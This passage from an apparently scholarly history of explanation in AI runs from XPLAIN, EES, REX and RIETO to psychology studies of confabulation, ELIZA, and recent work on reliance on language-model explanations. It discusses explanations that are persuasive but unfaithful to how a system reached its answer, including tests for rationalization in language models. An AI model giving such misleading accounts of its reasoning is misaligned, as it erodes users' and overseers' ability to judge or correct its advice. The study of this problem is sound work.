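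The writer must also handle patients who have both high calcium and low potassium. It checks the model to make sure that neither causes the other, because otherwise the program would reduce the dose twice for a single problem. It also checks that having both is worse than having one. It then places the reductions in sequence, so the second starts from the dose the first produced. Each reduction has to multiply the dose by a constant below one, since repeated subtraction could make the dose negative. The writer keeps refining goals until only built-in operations, such as multiplication, remain.

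The writer records its work in a refinement structure, a tree with the goal of administering digitalis at the top, more specific goals below, and the program's basic operations at the bottom. It also saves the facts that matched each pattern.

**The English generator** turns parts of the tree and the model into sentences. Whoever writes a domain principle can tag a step as of interest only to programmers. The generator leaves such steps out for doctors but can include them for someone maintaining the program.

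### Why the dose goes down

When the new Advisor asks for the potassium level and the doctor types "why?", the generator composes its answer from these parts. It takes the goal above the current step and prints that the system is anticipating digitalis toxicity. It then uses the matched facts to give the domain rationale that low potassium increases automaticity, which may lead to ventricular fibrillation, and that digitalis also increases automaticity. Finally, it turns the method into a statement that the system will therefore reduce the dose if it observes low potassium. If the doctor asks "why?" again at the calcium question, the generator gives a shorter answer that points out the similarity to potassium.

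The generator could also explain what the program had done for one patient. In Swartout's example, the calcium level is 13, which is above the threshold of 11, so the program multiplies the dose by 0.8, reducing it from 0.25 to 0.20.

XPLAIN used the medical reason for the calcium check to put that check into the program, unlike the reasons that Clancey supplied for MYCIN's meningitis rules. If someone deleted the link between calcium and automaticity and ran the program writer again, the pattern would no longer match calcium, and the new program would not reduce the dose for it. XPLAIN's justifications also differ in this way from reconstructive explanations, which a separate process builds after the answer.

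However, the writer used this reason before the consultation began. Swartout notes that the writer produces the program once and that it does not change afterward. During the consultation, the Advisor compares 13 with 11 and multiplies. It does not reason about automaticity then, so the justification describes how the step came to be in the program.

Swartout shows the old and new explanations side by side and calls the new ones superior. They answer the kind of question the Advisor's users had asked in 1979. But the paper reports no trial of XPLAIN with doctors, so it offers no evidence that the justifications helped anyone spot bad advice or prescribe more safely.

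Swartout did not think every explanation had to be accurate. He observed that teachers often begin with a simplified account that is wrong but easy to correct later, and he regretted that XPLAIN could not produce such "white lies". One version of the Advisor had cut the dose by a fixed percentage whenever potassium fell below a threshold, and a later version cut it more the lower the potassium was. He proposed keeping the old version so that the system could explain the simple threshold first and then how the current program differs. This explanation would be deliberately unfaithful, and a doctor who stopped reading halfway would have a false idea of the dose.

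### Explainable Expert Systems

Swartout and his colleagues next turned the approach into a general framework for building expert systems, called Explainable Expert Systems (EES). *Explainable (and Maintainable) Expert Systems* (Neches, Swartout and Moore, 1985) presented EES as a remedy for poor explanations and difficult maintenance, and traced both problems to builders' failure to record the knowledge and reasoning behind a system's design. The American defence research agency DARPA funded the work through its Strategic Computing Initiative, according to *Explanations in knowledge systems* (Swartout, Paris and Moore).

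The project's final report, Paris's *Explainable Expert Systems*, illustrates the framework with the Program Enhancement Advisor, which suggests improvements to Lisp programs. One suggestion is to replace the command "setq" with "setf". Both store a value, but setf can store it in more kinds of places. A conventional expert system would contain a rule for replacing setq with setf, but not the reason for it. In EES, the program writer derives the suggestion from the goal of making the user's program easier to maintain. The domain model defines a change as helping maintenance if the new construct has a more general use than the old one. The program writer finds the changes that fit this definition, including setq to setf, and records each step in a design history.

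EES also planned its explanations, in a way that shows how a program might suit an answer to its reader without inventing reasons. When the user asks why the system suggested the change, it adopts the goal of persuading the user to make it. It searches the design history for goals that the change serves and finds six, ranging from applying this particular change to improving the program in general. It narrows these to the two that the user is known to share, then picks the more specific one, making the program easier to maintain. Although the system aims to persuade, it draws every candidate reason from the record of how it arrived at its suggestion.

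If the user asks "why?" again, the answer gives the definition and compares the two commands. Paris remarks that MYCIN would have treated the second "why?" as a question about the next goal up, whereas most people would be asking about the last thing on the screen.

In *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, Moore and Paris (1991) list nine requirements. The first is fidelity: to deserve trust, an explanation must accurately reflect the system's knowledge and reasoning. Later authors call this faithfulness, while many papers on surrogate models use "fidelity" for the rate at which the surrogate agrees with the original model. Moore and Paris argue that, to achieve fidelity, a system must compose its explanations directly from the knowledge it uses to solve problems.

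They rule out canned text and templates because, as a system evolves, it is "impossible to ensure" that the text still reflects its behaviour. Swartout had called this only difficult. "Impossible" is hard to defend literally, since a programmer can always compare the text with the current code. It is more reasonable as a claim about the future, because nobody who writes a sentence today can ensure that it will match the code after other people have edited it.

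The other eight requirements mostly concern usefulness, and include sounding natural, answering follow-up questions and taking account of what the user already knows. The list has no rule for what a builder should give up when one of these conflicts with fidelity, for example if the clearest answer for a beginner were one of Swartout's white lies.

Moore and Paris report that developers had also used EES to build systems for diagnosing faults in a space station and in local computer networks, and for helping doctors choose treatments in cardiac intensive care. They reused many of the same explanation strategies in these systems. Swartout and Moore were still recommending the approach in 1993. Its central idea was to add explicit knowledge of strategy and of the domain to the expert system itself.

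### How far the guarantee reaches

The guarantee holds only if the program came from the recorded design. XPLAIN had written major portions of the Advisor but not all of it. The Advisor still lacked the routines for judging whether the patient was improving and the model of how the body excretes the drug. Developers could also write parts by hand. XPLAIN could translate these into English, but it had no record of the reasons behind them.

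Later editing poses a similar risk. Suppose a programmer changed the finished program directly, so that it reduced the dose for high calcium only in patients over 60, and did not run the writer again. The refinement structure would still hold the reasons for the old program, just as a written explanation becomes outdated when a programmer changes the code but forgets to update the sentence describing it.

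Swartout first planned to have people write the design record by hand, because he feared that automatic programming was too hard. A record written separately might not have matched the program. He changed his mind when he found that, once the computer held the medical knowledge in a rich enough form, getting it to write the program was not much harder. He suspected that this was true in general, but his evidence was one program about one group of drugs, and in 1981 he acknowledged that the conjecture was still unresolved.

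Even a complete record does not contain a reason for everything. XPLAIN cannot explain its built-in operations. This matters little for addition but more for the numbers that go into it. XPLAIN can explain why high calcium calls for a lower dose, but not why the factor is 0.8 instead of the old 0.75, because it obtained such constants by asking the developer. It also cannot explain the checks that the writer made before combining two reductions. Swartout conceded that whether two conditions are worse together than apart is a medical question, and that doctors should be able to ask about it.

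An explanation can accurately reflect a program's design and still be medically wrong. The old Advisor treated myxedema as a condition that makes the heart more sensitive to digitalis, and its explanation reported this faithfully. When Swartout tried to have XPLAIN derive the same step, myxedema failed a test that required its effect to add to those of the other conditions. He went back to the medical literature and learned that myxedema slows the kidneys' removal of the drug, so it belonged in a different part of the calculation.

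Writing out the reasons exposed the mistake in this case, but it might not have. If someone had entered a false link from myxedema to automaticity, the writer would have produced the step and the generator would have printed a fluent justification for it. A cardiologist might have caught the error more easily than in the old printout, because the false claim would have been written out, but a student would probably have believed it. Paris makes a related point about the Lisp adviser. She expects some programmers to deny that setf makes a program easier to maintain, and thinks the rationale is especially important to them because it helps them see why the system made its recommendation.

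The approach has no obvious counterpart for systems whose rules nobody wrote. Swartout considered analysing a finished program to recover the principles behind it, which would in theory allow any program to explain itself, but he doubted that this would be practical. The analyser would need about as much knowledge as XPLAIN, and it would have to guess, because the same code could fit more than one set of reasons. An explainer for a neural network has to work backwards from the finished system in this way, because training leaves no record of reasons like XPLAIN's refinement structure.

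Swartout's argument about canned text also does not apply directly to language models, because their explanations are not separate sentences that a programmer might forget to update. Retraining changes a model's advice and explanations together, but it does not make them agree. There was more reason to trust XPLAIN's explanations, because the system generated them from a record of how the program was written.

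## Reasons supplied after the fact, by people and by programs

Swartout and his colleagues tied each explanation to a record of how the program came to give its advice. Wick and Thompson argued in *Reconstructive Explanation* (1989) that a good explanation often has to reorganise the program's reasoning and add information to it. Wick added in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving* (1994) that human experts explain themselves in much the same way. The comparison is also a reason for caution, because psychologists had found that people's accounts of their own decisions can be wrong even when they are sincere and fluent.

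### Rationalization and its neighbours

To rationalize is to reach a conclusion in one way and then present other reasons as the ones that led to it. The psychoanalyst Ernest Jones brought the word into psychology in 1908. A manager, for example, dislikes a job applicant from the moment they shake hands. He rereads her CV looking for a weakness, finds a year without work, and tells his colleagues he turned her down because of the gap. He believes this, and the gap may be a good reason, but he would have rejected her without it.

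A manager who wants the job for his nephew might cite the same gap, knowing that it is a pretext, and he would be lying. If the applicant fell short on three of the six points on the manager's list and he mentions only the most important, her lack of experience, that is honest simplification, because the reason he gives did count.

Confabulation is a false account that someone gives in good faith because they do not realize they lack the information. Some confabulations do not concern reasons, as when patients with memory loss describe outings that never happened. In a well-known case that concerns reasons, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux studied a patient, P.S., whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the halves of his brain. They showed a chicken's claw to the left half, which controlled his speech, and a snowy scene to the right half, so the half that controlled speech did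 not see the snow. He picked out a matching picture with each hand, a chicken with the right and a shovel with the left, and explained that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

Many psychologists use "confabulation" for rationalization too, and a listener can seldom tell these cases apart from the explanation alone. But an experimenter can change one factor, see whether decisions change, and compare the result with the reasons people give.

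### Four identical pairs of stockings

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected experiments of this kind in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one, they posed as consumer researchers and asked 52 shoppers which of four pairs of nylon stockings was best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers' choices rose from 12% for the leftmost pair to 17%, 31% and 40% for the pairs to its right. Shoppers cited qualities such as knit or sheerness, and nobody mentioned position. When the interviewers asked whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

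Nisbett and Wilson also drew on an experiment that Norman Maier published in 1931. People had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. The solution was to fix a weight to one cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier walked past and set a cord swinging as if by accident, and many of them solved the problem within a minute. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint afterwards. One psychology professor said the idea had come to him with images of monkeys swinging through trees. Maier gave some people a useless hint before the useful one, and they credited the useless one.

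In a third experiment, students memorised pairs of words and then answered seemingly unrelated questions. Pairs such as "ocean–moon" made them more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across the set, such pairs doubled the rate of target answers, from about 10% to 20%. The students explained that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it. Researchers now use the same design to test for rationalization in language models, adding a cue and checking whether the model's explanation mentions it.

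Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. People who explain a choice are applying a theory, mostly learned from their culture, about what normally leads to such a choice. The explanation will be right if the theory is, but the person has not observed the cause. The best support comes from a study that Nisbett ran with Nancy Bellows. Participants read a job applicant's file, judged her on several qualities, and reported how much each fact about her had affected them. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed how much such facts would affect someone. The guesses closely matched the participants' reports. Neither matched the real effects for most of the judgements, though both were fairly accurate for judgements of her intelligence.

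The stocking experiment is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. If position had no effect, about 13 of the 52 shoppers should have chosen the right-hand pair, but about 21 did. Position may have swayed only about eight shoppers, and the rest could truthfully deny that it influenced them. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that a difference between group averages cannot show that a particular person's report is false. Ben Newell and David Shanks, in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making* (2014), proposed that shoppers looked along the row and kept the latest pair unless an earlier one had seemed better. On that account, a shopper who said "this one looked better knitted" may have been describing her actual comparison, while the interviewers had asked about position, an indirect cause she had no need to notice. But this does not explain why people in Maier's experiment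 credited a hint that had not helped them.

### What people can report

Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon thought that psychologists had been asking the wrong questions. In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), they started from a model in which the information someone is attending to stays briefly in short-term memory and can be put into words while it is there. Someone multiplying 36 by 24 in her head can say "144", then "720", then "864", because she holds each number in mind. She cannot report how she remembered that four sixes are 24, because only the result entered her attention.

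A reliable report must therefore meet three conditions. The person must have attended to the information, she must report it at the time or very soon afterwards, and she must be asked for the thought itself. Questions such as "why did you do that?" or "how do you usually do this?" prompt her to work out an answer that she may never have had in mind. The stockings interview fails the first and third conditions, so Ericsson and Simon could accept most of Nisbett and Wilson's results and still reject their general conclusion.

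In 2011, Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best combined the results of 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared people thinking aloud with people working in silence. Thinking aloud made almost no difference to performance (a correlation of −0.03), though it slowed people down. Asking people to explain or describe their thinking did change their performance, usually for the better. These results support Ericsson and Simon's claim that explaining is an additional activity that can alter the thinking it is supposed to describe, but they don't show that think-aloud reports are complete or true.

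### Explaining a choice one did not make

In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the one they found more attractive. On some trials the experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons for the choice. On three of these trials, he used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead, so any reasons a participant gave for having chosen it had to be wrong.

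Participants noticed about 13% of the swaps at the time. Including those who later claimed to have suspected something raised the figure to at most 26%. Those who noticed nothing explained why they had preferred a face they had turned down. One man said that he liked earrings, though the woman he had chosen wore none. The researchers compared these explanations with the ones people gave for their real choices and found no clear difference in emotion, detail or certainty. They called the effect choice blindness.

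The trick gave participants false evidence about what they had chosen, and it was reasonable for them to trust the photograph in their hand. The experiment shows how readily people produce reasons to fit a result, and that a listener could not have told these reasons from the ones participants gave for their real choices. It does not show that participants also invented the reasons for their real choices.

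Later work has reproduced the effect and found a limit to it. In *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?*, Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the experiment with a trained interviewer who helped participants describe how they had made some of their choices. With this help, participants detected 80% of the swaps. This fits Ericsson and Simon's view that what people can report depends on how and when someone asks.

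In experiments with 140 and 232 participants, Thomas Strandberg and colleagues (2018) secretly reversed some of people's answers to a political survey. In the first, participants corrected only about half of the reversals. Their opinions then moved towards the false answers, and the shift lasted at least a week. It was larger in people who had also given arguments for the false answers, so a reason invented for one decision can affect the next.

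### Experts asked for their rules

Builders of expert systems depended on people's reports about their own thinking, since the rules came from interviews. Clancey noticed that physicians often could not say why a rule they believed and followed was correct. Others offered rationalizations so slow and tentative that he did not think they were describing steps they consciously took. He did not fault them for this, because the steps between a fact and a conclusion are generally the same from patient to patient, so a practised doctor has no need to go through them.

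Clancey also described a use for reasons supplied after the fact. A doctor who has already diagnosed pneumonia may argue that the bacteria must have reached the blood from the lungs. Although this argument did not produce the diagnosis, it checks whether the findings fit together. If they don't, the diagnosis should be reconsidered.

In *Mind over Machine* (1986), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, described five stages of skill, from novice to expert. A novice driver follows explicit rules, such as changing gear at a certain speed. An expert recognises the situation from long experience and responds without applying rules. An interviewer who asks for her rules will therefore hear only those she learned as a beginner, even if he thinks they are the ones behind her expert performance.

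The brothers' evidence included a test of Julio Kaplan, an international chess master. He played at five seconds a move while adding up numbers that he heard at about one a second, and still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. This suggests that he was not working through his moves in words. But the test covered only one player in one kind of game, and the result would be the same if he were applying rules quickly without attending to them.

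The rules that experts stated could also work well. Victor Yu and colleagues (1979) asked eight specialists to judge treatments for ten meningitis cases without knowing who had proposed them. The specialists found MYCIN's treatments acceptable in 65% of their ratings, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for five members of Stanford's medical faculty. If the Dreyfus brothers were right about experts, MYCIN reached good advice by a method that the experts behind it did not use. Its explanations could then describe its own reasoning accurately but not that of doctors.

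### A line of reasoning and a line of explanation

In *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, Wick and Thompson (1992) distinguished the line of reasoning, the path an expert system actually follows to its result, from the line of explanation, the path an explainer lays out for the user. MYCIN had joined the two. Wick and Thompson argued that traces of the reasoning mostly suited the engineers who maintained a system, and they proposed a separately built, or reconstructive, explanation for everyone else.

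Their prototype, REX, worked in stages, which Lacave and Diez (2004) summarise in *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems*. The expert system passed on a set of clues about its reasoning, and a filter selected which of them reached the explainer. The explainer used its own store of knowledge about the subject to find concepts that justified the clues. A final module turned the result into English.

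One of their sample cases concerns a concrete dam under too much load. The findings are broken pipes in the foundation, slow drainage, high water pressure beneath the dam, and downstream sliding. The system's conclusion is erosion. The explanation arranges these in causal order. Water washes soil from under the dam, the pipes break, the water drains too slowly, the pressure rises, and the dam slides. An expert system might reach the same conclusion in a very different order, starting from the sliding, checking several other faults, and selecting erosion because most of the findings matched. An engineer reading a trace of that search would have to work out the causal order herself.

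Wick gave two reasons for departing from the trace. First, a program's method may be too complicated for its users, in which case the explainer can substitute "a second more understandable approach". Second, citing Ericsson and Simon, he wrote that human experts remember few details of how they solved a problem, so they combine what they remember with related knowledge, such as textbook material. He suggested that the freedom to do this may be partly why human explanations are so good.

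Ericsson and Simon are difficult to cite in support of reconstructed explanations, because they treated a reconstructed answer as poor evidence of how someone had solved a problem. Human experts also reconstruct partly because they have no choice, whereas an expert system can keep a complete record. The choice-blindness experiments give a reason to doubt that the quality of a human explanation is a good guide to its accuracy, since participants explained the swapped photographs in as much detail and as confidently as the others. The argument from users' needs still holds, because an engineer may need the story about the dam, provided she does not mistake it for a description of the program's search.

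REX placed some limits on the explainer. According to Barzilay, McCullough and colleagues, in *A New Approach to Expert System Explanations*, it built a causal chain from the data the expert system had received to the conclusion the system had already reached, so both ends were fixed. The filter controlled how much lay between them. Kühn and Birk (1993), in *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans*, note that REX could be set to tie the explanation more or less closely to the trace.

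With a loose setting, the explainer could give a convincing justification for a badly reasoned diagnosis. Suppose the expert system blamed erosion only because it had a rule to do so for every dam over fifty years old. If the filter dropped that rule, the explainer could still connect the pipes, the drainage and the pressure to erosion. The engineer would correctly approve the diagnosis, and would then trust the program with the next old dam, where the fault might be something else.

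### Whether a separate explanation deceives the user

Kühn and Birk addressed this objection in a section on whether merely reconstructive explanation deceives the user. Their program, RIETO, explained plans for cutting metal parts on a lathe without using the planner's trace. They accepted the objection for developers, who need a trace to check that the planner uses its knowledge correctly, but argued that the lathe operator mainly needs to know whether the plan is good.

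They distinguished three solutions: S<sub>O</sub>, which works best in practice; S<sub>P</sub>, which the planner chose; and S<sub>E</sub>, for which the explainer has the most convincing arguments. An explainer misleads the user if S<sub>E</sub> is far from S<sub>O</sub>. The distance between S<sub>E</sub> and S<sub>P</sub>, which is close to what other authors mean by unfaithfulness, matters less to the user. They thought S<sub>E</sub> would normally be better than S<sub>P</sub>, because the explainer examines one feature of the plan at a time and can use knowledge that the planner had to leave out in order to finish.

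When a user asks why a feature has a certain value, RIETO collects the rules and recommendations whose conclusions mention that feature. It keeps those whose conditions hold for the part, then those that are consistent with the rest of the plan, and picks the one that fits the case most specifically. In the sample session, the user clicks on the insert, the replaceable cutting tip, and asks why its size is 15. RIETO displays a recommendation to use a square insert of size 15 for cuts with a medium chip section. The user can then ask for the reason behind the recommendation and for its source, which is a basic textbook.

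An explainer like this can find fault with a plan, which a trace cannot. If no applicable rule supports a value, RIETO reports that it cannot justify the value and lists the rules that favour another. A user can also propose a different value and see the arguments for and against each. When all the arguments favour the user's value, RIETO reports that the alternative is better. A machinist who suspects the cutting speed is too high would probably learn more from this than from the planner's steps.

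The third criterion is a weak point in the defence. Kühn and Birk write that this criterion "introduces a bias in favor of the given solution", yet they later recommend reconstructive explanation because the problem solver does not bias it. If one applicable rule supports the planner's value and four oppose it, asking "why?" brings up the supporting rule. The other four appear only if the user asks "why not?" about a different value or requests everything RIETO holds on the subject. Users will probably do that if they already doubt the plan, but they have little reason to if they trust it.

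Their claim about S<sub>E</sub> is also an assumption, and they report no trial that measured it. As with XPLAIN, one false entry in the shared knowledge base could produce both a bad plan and a justification for it. In Kühn and Birk's method, an expert used textbook extracts and his own experience to explain existing plans from a filing cabinet, because working out a new plan took a long time. RIETO's knowledge therefore included reasons that a person had supplied after the fact.

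Southwick had already warned that an explanation may leave users happy with a conclusion without giving them the means to refute it. Reconstructive explanation also conflicted with the fidelity requirement that Moore and Paris had set out in 1991. Both objections were arguments from principle, and defenders of reconstructive explanation had little more to offer. Wick and Thompson claimed significant improvements over earlier explanations. Wick also reported that, after heated disputes in 1988 and 1990, most participants at a 1993 workshop accepted explanation as a task on the same level as solving the problem, but their agreement doesn't show how often such explanations conceal a fault.

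Wick also wanted explanations to feed back into the reasoning. Many people have noticed a mistake while explaining their work to a colleague, and he hoped that a program's attempt to justify a learned rule might expose exceptions in the same way. But Strandberg's results suggest that if the explainer finds a plausible justification for a bad rule, the program may come to rely on the rule more.

Barzilay and colleagues objected to REX on practical grounds, because REX had to repeat much of the expert system's reasoning. They kept a separate body of knowledge for explanation but had the expert system fill it in while it reasoned. Their program recommended security measures for computer systems. Internally, its relation "prevents" linked five things: a defence, its location, the damage it prevents, the places where it does so, and the kinds of damage that would disable it. The version for users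 linked only the defence and the damage. The resulting sentence was readable and came from the run itself, but it did not tell users what could disable the defence.

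## Explanations that convince whether or not they are accurate

Kühn and Birk's critics feared that a persuasive explanation could hide a bad plan. Much earlier, the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum had shown that a program could win people's confidence without explaining anything. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) described a program that held typed conversations in English. Its best-known script imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly turns patients' remarks back to them.

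### What Weizenbaum feared

ELIZA looks for a keyword in the user's sentence and tries its patterns. If the user types "You are very helpful", the program replaces "you" with "I", matches the result to a pattern, and inserts the remaining words into a stock reply to produce "What makes you think I am very helpful". Each pattern can have several stock replies, which ELIZA uses in rotation, so the same remark may get a different answer later. If it finds no keyword, it prints something like "Please go on" or returns to an earlier remark that contained the word "my".

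Weizenbaum modeled ELIZA's conversations on psychotherapy because a therapist can appear to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. ELIZA's users made the same assumption about the program, and Weizenbaum found it very hard to convince some of them that it was not human.

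Weizenbaum saw a danger in ELIZA's illusion of understanding, because it might lead people to trust a program's judgement. People were increasingly basing important decisions on computer output, and those responsible had to judge whether to believe it, much as ELIZA's users did. He had already written about such illusions in 1962, in an article on a program that played five-in-a-row. Berry (2023) quotes the article in *The Limits of Computation*. In it, Weizenbaum measured the success of an "artificially intelligent" program as the percentage of observers it fooled, multiplied by how long they stayed fooled.

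ELIZA's users drew mistaken conclusions about the program's abilities, which is a different problem from a false explanation. If a loan program refuses someone because of her postcode but prints "Your income is too low", a programmer can replace that statement with a true one. The same fix wasn't possible for ELIZA, because it gave no reasons for its replies.

In 1966 Weizenbaum expected an accurate explanation to dispel the illusion that a program understands its user. His article opens with the saying that to explain is to explain away, and he adds that once someone explains a program's inner workings plainly enough, "its magic crumbles away". He was less hopeful in his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). His secretary had watched him work on ELIZA for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. He wrote that he had not realised that brief contact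 with a simple program could "induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". The anecdote is weak evidence for such a strong claim, because she may have wanted privacy without believing that the program understood her.

Weizenbaum also made an objection in the book that no explanation could remove. In a passage that Berry quotes, he grants that computers might sometimes reach correct judicial or psychiatric decisions, but insists that they would do so on bases no human being should accept. In 1972 he had complained that nobody was responsible any longer for "what the machine says", which left people no basis for challenging it. One early reviewer of the book replied that a program becomes less dangerous if it can show its reasoning and answer questions about its assumptions. This is a good answer to the 1972 complaint if the explanations are accurate, but inaccurate ones give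 people another bad reason to trust the program.

### Persuasion as a design goal

The MYCIN team openly wanted the program's explanations, which came from the rules it had run, to persuade. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* gives five reasons for wanting an expert system to explain itself: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. Acceptance concerns the system as a whole. Users and managers who find its reasoning sensible on several test cases will be more likely to trust it on new ones. Persuasion concerns the case at hand. Doctors are morally and legally responsible for acting on a program's advice, so they must understand it and may sometimes need convincing.

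The reasoning about acceptance works only if the explanations are faithful. A doctor who approves of MYCIN's reasoning about five patients has some reason to trust it with a sixth, because MYCIN will use the same rules again. Explanations built separately to suit the conclusions, like the one about the dam, would give the doctor no such reason.

Wallis and Shortliffe (1982), in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, wanted explanations to represent the program's reasoning adequately and, where necessary, to persuade users that unexpected advice was appropriate. These aims can conflict, because surprise is often a doctor's first sign that the advice is wrong.

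Their prototype shortened its explanations to suit the reader. It rated every concept for complexity and generally left out those too simple or too difficult for the user. For example, if a user at level 3 of 10 asked how hyperparathyroidism (overactive parathyroid glands) causes kidney stones, the program would answer that hyperparathyroidism causes high blood calcium, which causes the stones. The full chain in its knowledge base has seven links, each with a certainty factor, and two of these factors are only 0.6 and 0.5. Multiplying the factors along the chain, as MYCIN did, gives about 0.22, which is weak support. The printed sentences contain no numbers and use "caused by" throughout, so the short version is easier to read but also sounds more certain.

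In *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, Teach and Shortliffe (1981) asked 146 physicians to rate 15 possible demands on a consultation program from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). The physicians rated the ability to explain its decisions highest, with a mean of 1.42, and never making an incorrect diagnosis second lowest, at −0.45. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that physicians would reject a program that gave dogmatic advice, however accurate the advice was, and recommended that programs justify their advice in "understandable and persuasive" terms.

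The survey does not show that doctors cared more about explanation than accuracy. The item about diagnosis described perfect performance, a standard that human consultants don't meet either. The doctors were also rating a list of desirable features rather than deciding whether to use a real program, and 85 of them had signed up for a course on medical computing. None of the 15 items covered whether an explanation should match the way the program reached its advice, so the survey did not measure how much doctors valued faithfulness.

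Moore and Paris made persuasion a formal goal of their system. Their published plan for the advice about "setq" and "setf" starts with the intended result, that the user adopts the goal of making the recommended change. The planner divides this into recommending the change and trying to persuade the user to make it. It mentions only one of the many differences between the two commands, the one relevant to the shared goal of easier maintenance. It also defines "generalized variable" because its user model indicates that the user does not know the term.

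This explanation meets their requirement of fidelity. But the planner selects facts for their effect on the user, and the published plan has no step for mentioning a drawback, even if, for example, the user's colleagues were less familiar with the new command. A writer with the same goal who did not have to use the system's own knowledge could also choose reasons that had played no part in the advice.

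### Reasons with no content

Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz (1978) tested whether a reason needs any content to be effective. An experimenter asked 120 people who were about to use a photocopier to let the experimenter go first. Some people were given no reason, some were told "because I'm in a rush", and some were told "because I have to make copies". The last has the form of a reason but adds nothing, since people use photocopiers to make copies. Langer and her colleagues called it "placebic" information, after the placebo in a drug trial.

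When a woman asked to copy 5 pages, 60% of people agreed if she gave no reason, 94% if she said she was in a rush, and 93% if she said only that she had to make copies. When she asked to copy 20 pages, that empty reason made no difference, with 24% agreeing whether or not she gave it, while 42% agreed if she said she was in a rush.

People often cite the first result without the second. Together they suggest that an empty reason persuades people when agreeing is little trouble, but not when they have more cause to listen. The groups that produced the 60% and the 93% were also small, with 15 people in each, so the famous difference is five people.

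Malin Eiband and colleagues (2019) tested the same idea with a computer program in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. Thirty people, split into three groups, used a prototype that recommended food with no explanations, real explanations, or placebic ones. Reported trust was similar for the placebic and real explanations. A study this small could easily miss a moderate difference, and people who report trusting a system may not follow its advice. But the result at least shows that a rise in trust is poor evidence that an explanation has given users any information.

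### Reliance on right and wrong advice

In *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice* (1995), L. Richard Ye and Paul Johnson asked twenty practising auditors to judge the conclusions of a simulated expert system. The auditors could see three types of explanation: traces, justifications and descriptions of the system's strategy. Explanations made the auditors more willing to accept the conclusions, and justifications changed their attitudes most.

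Justification, the most persuasive type of explanation, was also the type that Swartout had found a conventional expert system could not derive from its own code. This makes it harder for explanations to be both faithful and convincing. Ye and Johnson expected their findings to apply in fields like auditing, where decisions matter a great deal and are hard to check. An inaccurate justification would also do the most harm in such fields.

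Many researchers nevertheless treated greater acceptance as a benefit. Darlington (2008), in *Using Explanation Facilities in Healthcare Expert Systems*, recommended explanations partly because studies had found that users were more likely to follow a system's advice when the system explained it. Greater acceptance helps patients only if the advice is good, or if the explanations make users more likely to follow good advice than bad advice.

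Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) tested the second possibility in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* Crowd workers judged whether reviews of beer and books were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. The researchers gave them advice from AI systems chosen to be about as accurate as the workers. Some workers saw only the system's answer and confidence, while others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words in a review.

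People working with the system's advice did better than either people or the system alone. Adding explanations did not improve results further, but it made people more likely to accept the system's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

Explanations can lead people to accept more of a system's answers without improving their own accuracy. Suppose a system is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions. Without explanations, people accept 85% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. With explanations, they accept 90% and 60%. They gain four correct answers by accepting more of the system's right answers, but lose four by accepting more of its wrong ones. Their score stays at 80, though they would report more trust in the system.

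Experiments with language models have found the same pattern. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with a model's help. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, both correct and incorrect. People relied less on incorrect answers when they were given links to sources or when the explanation contradicted itself.

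In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) studied how confident people were that a model's answers were correct. People who read the model's ordinary explanations overestimated its accuracy. Longer explanations raised their confidence further, even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to match the model's internal confidence (the probability it gave to its answer), people's estimates became more accurate and they could better distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

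Both studies used models that developers have since replaced, so their exact numbers may not apply to current systems. A more accurate model would give users fewer wrong answers to accept, but also less practice at catching errors. Neither study suggests that better-written explanations would make people more sceptical.

These experiments show that people often respond to an explanation's presence, length and fluency when they should respond to its evidence. They measured whether people accepted wrong answers, not whether the explanations were faithful.

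### Why faithfulness needs its own test

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) imagine a judge who uses a program's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, and who takes the accompanying explanation as a description of how the program decided. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case, because an obviously bad one would at least put the judge on guard.

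They rejected people's ratings as a test of faithfulness, and they also advised researchers against scoring explanations by their similarity to ones that people have written. Suppose a program labels film reviews as positive or negative, and people mark "dull" as the reason a certain review is negative. The program, however, relies on the reviewer's name, because it has learned that she dislikes everything. A method that highlights "dull" scores well because it matches the human answer, while one that highlights her name scores badly, even though it has found the fault that a developer needs to know about. The usual scoring would reward the wrong method whenever the program's reasons differ from people's.

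Jacovi and Goldberg objected only to researchers presenting evidence that an explanation is plausible as evidence that it is faithful, not to plausible explanations themselves. Kühn and Birk's lathe operator may be content with an independent argument for a cutting speed, but the judge needs to know what the program used, because the law may forbid some grounds even when the prediction is correct.

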